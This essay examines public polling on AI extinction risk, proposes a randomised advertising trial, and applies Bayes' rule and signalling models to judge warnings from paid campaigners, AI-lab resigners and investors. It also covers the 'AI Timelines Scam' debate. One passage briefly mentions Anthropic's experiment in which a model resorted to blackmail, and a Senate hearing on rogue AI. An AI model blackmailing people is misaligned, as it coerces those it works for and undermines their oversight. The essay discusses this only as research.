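In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In Shor's polling, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could pose such a threat. The Seismic Foundation found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships.

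These findings are compatible. Someone who rates the danger of extinction at 6 out of 10 and the danger to jobs at 8 will tell one pollster that they are concerned about extinction and tell another that it comes last. The first question measures agreement, while the second measures salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things people care about. Agreeing is easy because the pollster has already raised the subject and a person gives up nothing by saying yes. The wording also makes it easier to agree, since a voter can think it "somewhat likely" that AI "could" pose a threat while putting the chance of extinction at one in a hundred.

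After its sudden rise, AI was still 22nd of the 39 issues that Shor asks voters to rank, about level with crime. Mowshowitz, who wants people to worry more, thought the apparent hostility to AI in that month's polls would probably shrink once pollsters allowed for how little most people think about it. On election day, two months later, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to the exit poll that the Daily Caller News Foundation cites. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the exit poll asked about one subject, and the same voter could have called inflation, immigration and healthcare major factors as well. It also combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for reasons unrelated to what AI systems might do.

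About two-thirds of voters already agree that AI could threaten humanity, so advertisements meant to warn the public don't have many people left to persuade, and those who remain are probably the hardest to convince. They could do far more to change how much voters care about the subject. A sponsored video that changes no one's mind could still succeed by reminding people of something they believe but rarely think about.

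Persuading very few people may also be enough. Mowshowitz reports that Representative Greg Casar came to fear extinction from AI directly through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Casar is now behind a bill to ban superintelligence. National polls would not detect his change of mind, but few advertising campaigns have led to a bill in Congress. Soares had struggled for years to interest lawmakers, but when he arrived for a meeting with one representative after Coxon's post, about six came in with questions.

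### Experiments with messages

Researchers can better test whether a message changes opinion by controlling who sees it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran the University of Zurich study that supports Adelstein's reply to the donors' critics. In three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, they randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described the harm it does now or stressed its benefits. They then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

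The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but not less concerned about present harms. So a few headlines can change what people say they fear. The result doesn't show whether politicians or journalists, who have limited time, neglect one subject for the other.

The more recent experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests the same, but only 97 people read its articles about catastrophic risks. They also read several pages of text, which is much more than a headline or a clip contains.

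Both experiments probably overstate what a real campaign can do. The researchers had participants' attention, but an advertiser has to compete for it with everything else on the screen. Participants also answered soon after reading, before opponents could respond, friends could disagree or other news could intervene. On the other hand, a campaign can repeat its message for months through people viewers trust, which a short survey can't imitate.

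Campaigners mostly rely on much less formal tests. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research worked out how to talk about extinction by trying lines on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. Technical terms failed, but "I think we might all die" got people to ask for more. He learned which line starts a conversation, but not what those strangers believed a month later.

### A randomised advertising trial

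ControlAI or FLI could find out whether its advertising works for a small part of what it hopes to spend. A simple trial would go like this:

1. Survey 18,000 adults about many political issues, with AI as one of them.
2. Choose half of them at random, and show that half a warning about AI in their social media feeds for a month. Show the others an advertisement for an unrelated charity.
3. Survey everyone again a week after the campaign and three months after it, without mentioning the advertisements.
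4. Compare the two halves on three things: how many think AI could threaten humanity, where they rank AI among other issues, and how many write to their representative when a link invites them to.

Chance alone decides who sees the advertisement, so the breach, the resignations and the election would affect both halves equally. Any difference between the halves that is too large to be luck must come from the advertisement.

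The trial has to be large because the effect is likely to be small. If 64% of the comparison group think AI could threaten humanity, researchers would need about 9,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise to 66%, but only about 1,400 to detect a rise to 69%. If half of the people targeted never notice the advertisement, a two-point effect on those who do becomes a one-point effect on the whole targeted group, and researchers would need 36,000 people in each group.

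Showing the warning 20 times to each of 9,000 people would take 180,000 views and cost about $1,600 at YouTube's average price. Surveying 18,000 people three times, at $3 per completed questionnaire, would cost $162,000, about 1% of the $16 million that ControlAI would like to spend on advertising each year. A third group of the same size could see a more alarming version without the caveats. The organisers would then know whether exaggeration persuades people or only attracts them, which the evidence from headlines and video titles doesn't settle.

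This design will underestimate the effect of warnings if they work mainly by getting people to talk to one another, as the reaction to Coxon's post suggests, because the comparison group will hear about them too. Researchers could avoid this by randomising whole cities, but that would cost much more.

New York's 12th district came close to being an accidental experiment in whether paid campaigns change opinion. The two networks spent about $23 million in a few square miles of Manhattan, and people across the river saw much less of the advertising. Polling both places with the same questions about AI, before and after the advertising, would have shown more about its effect on opinion than the primary result could.

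## How far a speaker's incentives should lower trust in a warning

A speaker's incentives can't refute a warning, but they can remove most of the reason to believe it on the speaker's word. Someone who learns that a speaker lives on donations from people afraid of AI has learned nothing new about AI. A burglar-alarm salesman on commission can be right about the burglaries in a street, but his customers learn little from the fact that he sounds worried, because he would probably sound worried in a safe street too.

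### The calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the discount. It is simplest with odds, where a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(speaker warns if the danger is real) ÷ P(speaker warns if it is not)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would give the warning if the danger is real, divided by the probability that they would give it if the danger is not real. If the ratio is 1, the warning was equally likely either way, so the listener has learned nothing about the danger from it. "The danger is real" must mean something specific, for example that companies, unless governments stop them, will lose control of a system able to kill most people.

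The table applies the rule to a listener who starts at 10% and asks one of three speakers about the danger. All the probabilities for the speakers are invented.

| Speaker | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Ratio | Listener's estimate after a warning | After silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has no stake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% | 3% |
| Earns money by warning | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 12% | 3% |
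| Loses by warning | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 53% | 7% |

A warning from the speaker with no stake raises the listener's odds from 1:9 to 4:9, or from a probability of 10% to 31%. A warning from the paid speaker moves that probability by less than two percentage points, even though the speaker may be completely sincere. The paid speaker's likelihood ratio is low because they would warn whether or not the warning was true, perhaps out of greed, or perhaps because a funder picked someone who would have been worried anyway.

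If a paid campaigner stopped warning, that would be as informative as silence from someone with no stake, so a statement from MIRI that the danger had shrunk would deserve a lot of attention. Silence from people who would lose by speaking is much weaker evidence that the danger is low. Mowshowitz says AI companies discourage their staff from discussing extinction. If he is right, most employees' silence about it is only slightly reassuring.

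The result also depends on the listener's initial estimate. Someone who shares Yann LeCun's view that the chance is below 0.01% would end below about 0.1% even after hearing the most credible speaker in the table. Two readers can therefore disagree about whether a resignation is alarming even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

The same calculation applies to people with a financial incentive to reassure. Suppose an investor in AI companies would play down the danger 80% of the time if it were real and 95% of the time if it were not. The investor's reassurance should lower the listener's estimate that the danger is real only from 10% to about 9%. A reader who discounts MIRI's warnings because of its donors should also discount Marc Andreessen's reassurances because his firm invests in AI.

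### Ten grantees of one funder

If ten paid speakers were independent witnesses, the listener could multiply their likelihood ratios. Ten ratios of 1.19 come to about 5.6, which would raise a 10% belief in the danger to 38%. But suppose one funder chose all ten because they were already worried. So many AI researchers are worried that the funder could probably find ten sincere, well-qualified people to give the warning whether or not the danger was real. The combined ratio would then be close to 1, and the listener should stay near 10%.

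Counting repeated warnings as independent evidence is a worse mistake when the speakers seem disinterested, because the listener gives each warning more weight. Suppose a listener starts out thinking a danger is 10% likely to be real, and each warning is four times as likely to be given if the danger is real as if it is not. Ten independent warnings would take the listener to near certainty, but if all ten speakers were repeating one person's judgement, the right answer would be 31%.

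After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the researcher Parker Thayer found that officers of Encode AI, the AI Policy Network and the AI Futures Project had shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes. According to Thayer, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $516,000 for Encode AI, $2 million for an affiliate of the AI Policy Network and more than $2.5 million for the AI Futures Project, all from Jaan Tallinn. A hostile opinion piece in The Daily Wire quotes Thayer and concludes that powerful interests had coordinated the announcement. The funding doesn't establish that, since people who work on the same subject often share news quickly. But a reader who counted the three posts as three separate endorsements would be overcounting, because all three groups would probably have welcomed such a warning from almost anyone.

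Shared funding matters much less when grantees bring separate evidence. If one of them runs an experiment that a sceptic can repeat, listeners can judge the experiment and largely ignore who paid for it.

### What an interested speaker can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel modelled a speaker who knows more than the listener, loses nothing by talking and wants a somewhat different response from the one the listener would choose. They proved that such a speaker can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies. The listener can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

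*Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides (Wolitzky 2024), works through a simple version. To apply it to AI, suppose the danger is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and the speaker wants the listener to believe a figure 10 points too high. In the most informative outcome, the speaker has only two credible messages, "below 30" and "above 30", and the listener assumes the middle of the range, 15 or 65. If the true figure is 20, the speaker wants the listener to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65. Saying "above 30" would overshoot, so the speaker has no reason to exaggerate. The cutoff is 30 because at that figure the speaker wants the listener to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.

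Each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. If the bias is 2 points, the speaker can use five ranges, with boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64. If the bias is 25 points or more, no message is informative. A listener who hears "37%" from a speaker with a moderate bias should therefore take it to mean something like "fairly high".

A warning conveys no information if the speaker wants the greatest possible alarm regardless of the facts. Probably few speakers are like that, since most seem to want the public to be about as worried as they are. The model also assumes that the listener knows the direction of the speaker's bias. People disagree about that direction for AI companies, because some think warnings help to sell the product and others think they frighten voters.

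Listeners need much less trust in a speaker whose argument they can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with models in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. In those models, a suspicious listener can learn a great deal from a self-interested speaker by assuming the worst about whatever is missing. If an AI company is known to have tested for ten dangers but publishes results for only nine, readers will suspect that the tenth test went badly, so a company with a good result would publish it.

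Listeners can correct for a speaker's incentives only if they know what to look for. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competing sources, while competition is not generally enough to protect a naive one. Competition helps more when the competitors' interests are strongly opposed. Most viewers of Drew Spartz's video about the blackmail experiment had not read Anthropic's paper, so they couldn't know that he had left out its main caveat. A rival who wanted to embarrass him would have had a good reason to tell them.

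### Resignations

A warning is also more credible when the speaker gives something up to make it, because someone who did not mean it would rarely accept that loss. Such a statement or act is called a costly signal. Resigning from an AI company is good evidence of sincere fear. It is weaker evidence of danger, partly because sincere people can be wrong and partly because the companies employ so many people. If one employee in a thousand would resign with a public warning even when the danger was small, a workforce of 5,000 would produce about five such resignations.

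Daniel Kokotajlo took the clearest financial risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take back former employees' shares, so he may have lost much less than he feared. That hardly weakens his refusal as evidence of his sincerity, because he expected the loss when he decided.

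Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of advanced AI, and he testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI in the autumn of 2026. He may have hoped for some of this in 2024, but he could surely have found work in AI safety without risking most of his savings. His decision to leave still deserves more weight than his current forecasts. His job now depends on interest in the danger, so his forecasts need the same discount as any grantee's.

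It is harder to estimate how much Coxon gave up. The Daily Wire reports that he was 27 and had spent about three years at OpenAI and at most five months at Anthropic. It mentions reports that his Anthropic shares will not vest, meaning that he left too early to own them. If so, he gave up a salary and shares he would have earned by staying. It is not publicly known whether he still owns OpenAI shares. The article treats that possibility as a reason to suspect a marketing stunt, but Coxon's post raised the idea of a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would be unlikely to increase the value of OpenAI shares.

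Coxon's resignation got him interviews on Fox News and CNN and a reputation that could lead to a job in advocacy. He could expect some attention, since he had arranged an interview with the *Wall Street Journal* in advance, but he can't have counted on this much, because earlier resignations had drawn far less. The modest attention he could reasonably expect should only slightly reduce the weight we give his resignation.

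His testimony is strongest on what AI researchers say in private, because he heard it himself. It tells outsiders less about whether those researchers are right. Lichtenberg reports that colleagues at Anthropic backed him, and how much weight their support deserves depends on whether warnings hurt or help the company. If warnings hurt it, these colleagues risked their own interests and resemble the third speaker in the table, with a ratio of 10. If The Daily Wire is right that warnings advertise the product and bring helpful regulation, they resemble the second, with a ratio of 1.19.

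Robert O'Callahan's resignation from Google in 2026 drew far less attention. He had been working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and wrote that he enjoyed the work and loved his colleagues but thought AI was already progressing too fast. He gave no figure for what he was giving up. He had so little publicity to gain that his motives are perhaps easier to trust than those of the other two. But he reported no private conversations or hidden test results, and designing chips gives him no special knowledge of whether people could control a superhuman system. His resignation is mainly evidence that one more insider was worried enough to quit.

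### Whether readers discount enough

Readers can adjust for a speaker's incentives only if they know about them, which is why newsrooms disclose who funds their reporters. Experiments suggest that disclosure is often not enough.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of jars of coins. According to Cain's dissertation, the 147 students were either estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, or advisers, who could examine it closely. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high. In one group with this conflict of interest, estimators saw a note in large type under the advice disclosing the conflict.

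Estimators guessed, with help from advisers, how much money was in jars that held $18.16 on average. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16 and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Relative to unconflicted advice, disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration, from $3.68 to $7.68. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for this, so they earned less when the conflict was disclosed than when it was hidden.

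Advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or because they feel that listeners who have had fair warning can look after themselves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). They found strong support for the second, but the first was less clear because a smaller group of advisers toned down their advice after disclosure. A writer who declares a grant from a worried donor could also either exaggerate more or tone down the message. Disclosure can also increase trust if readers take it as a sign of honesty, so Soares and Yudkowsky's page about their own incentives might make some people less sceptical of their book.

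In an experiment in Cain's dissertation, he and Moore gave 112 students a figure that was 50% too high or too low, such as 422 million or 141 million for the population of the United States, then asked for the true number. Some students read that the figure came from someone trying to get an artificially high answer. The warning made no significant difference, and the students' answers still followed the number they had seen. Similarly, a reader who hears a campaigner put the chance of extinction at 25% may keep something close to that figure in mind even after learning who paid the campaigner.

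In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers recommended the worse of two lotteries because they would profit from it. When this conflict of interest was not disclosed, 52% of people followed the advice. Disclosure raised that to 81%, even though people trusted the advice less. They apparently followed it because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The effect shrank when people could choose in private, as newsletter readers do, so it is less relevant to warnings about AI.

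Other experimenters have found that disclosure helps when listeners get feedback, when they can punish bad advice or when professional norms are strong. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. They argue that real conflicts of interest usually bias people who believe what they say. Cain is defending his own earlier results, but anyone can check the experimental designs he criticises. The argument fits warnings about AI well, because most messengers seem sincere and nobody can soon tell them whether a forecast for 2100 was too high.

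In one of the 2011 experiments, people gave less weight to a conflicted adviser when they also heard from one without a conflict. This happened only when they received both opinions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Newspapers could recreate part of this setup by printing the median estimate from a survey of AI researchers beside a campaigner's, though some of the researchers have interests too.

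None of these experiments used a politically divisive subject. The students had no reason to dislike their advisers, but someone who already distrusts effective altruists may treat a grant from Coefficient as proof that the recipient is wrong. Disclosing the grant could therefore lower that person's trust in the warning too much.

### The dispute over "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam" that predictions of the early arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, attract money. She gave the example of the Human Brain Project, whose founder promised in 2009 to simulate a human brain within ten years. The project received €1.3 billion from the European Union and fell far short. She also thought AI researchers punished critics such as Gary Marcus for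 pointing out the technology's limits. She concluded that the public was "being duped into believing a lie", though she did not accuse most people of conscious lying and allowed that AGI might arrive within 20 years.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected first to the words "lie" and "scam", which he thought unfair to people who honestly report biased reasoning. His more important objection was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards late predictions, or about the bias of either American political party. If so, Taylor's essay was about as likely to be written whether or not its claim was true, and its existence should change nobody's mind. Taylor answered that she could not have written an equally compelling essay about the opposite bias without lying. She also pointed out that courts let each side present its own case.

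Other critics supplied evidence for that opposite essay. Many AI researchers remembered funding collapses that followed inflated promises, so they had a reason to sound cautious, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had both said publicly that AGI was far away. Taylor's evidence about the treatment of critics also weakened when Zachary Lipton, one of the professors she quoted, said that he agreed with many of her points but that she had taken his words slightly out of context. She added a correction. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing, which would have been a better way to find the direction of the bias than collecting examples of only one kind.

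Progress since 2019 has favored the people Taylor criticised. Six years later, one participant in the discussion admitted having been "way too bearish" and wrote that AI's boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. A biased forecaster can still be right, so this doesn't show that the incentives were harmless. But a reader who treated the incentive as evidence that AGI was far away could have been badly wrong. The essay was also about when AGI would arrive, so its failure as a guide to timing is little evidence about whether AGI would be dangerous.

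Taylor's argument about secrecy was stronger. She described an AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that publishing them would speed up AI development. Outsiders could not check those reasons and had only the organisation's word, so its interests mattered a great deal. Her critics replied that secrecy can be sensible, as it was for early research on nuclear weapons. One of them proposed that forecasters publish their probabilities anyway and state how much of each estimate rests on reasons they won't share. Readers could then direct most of their suspicion at that part.
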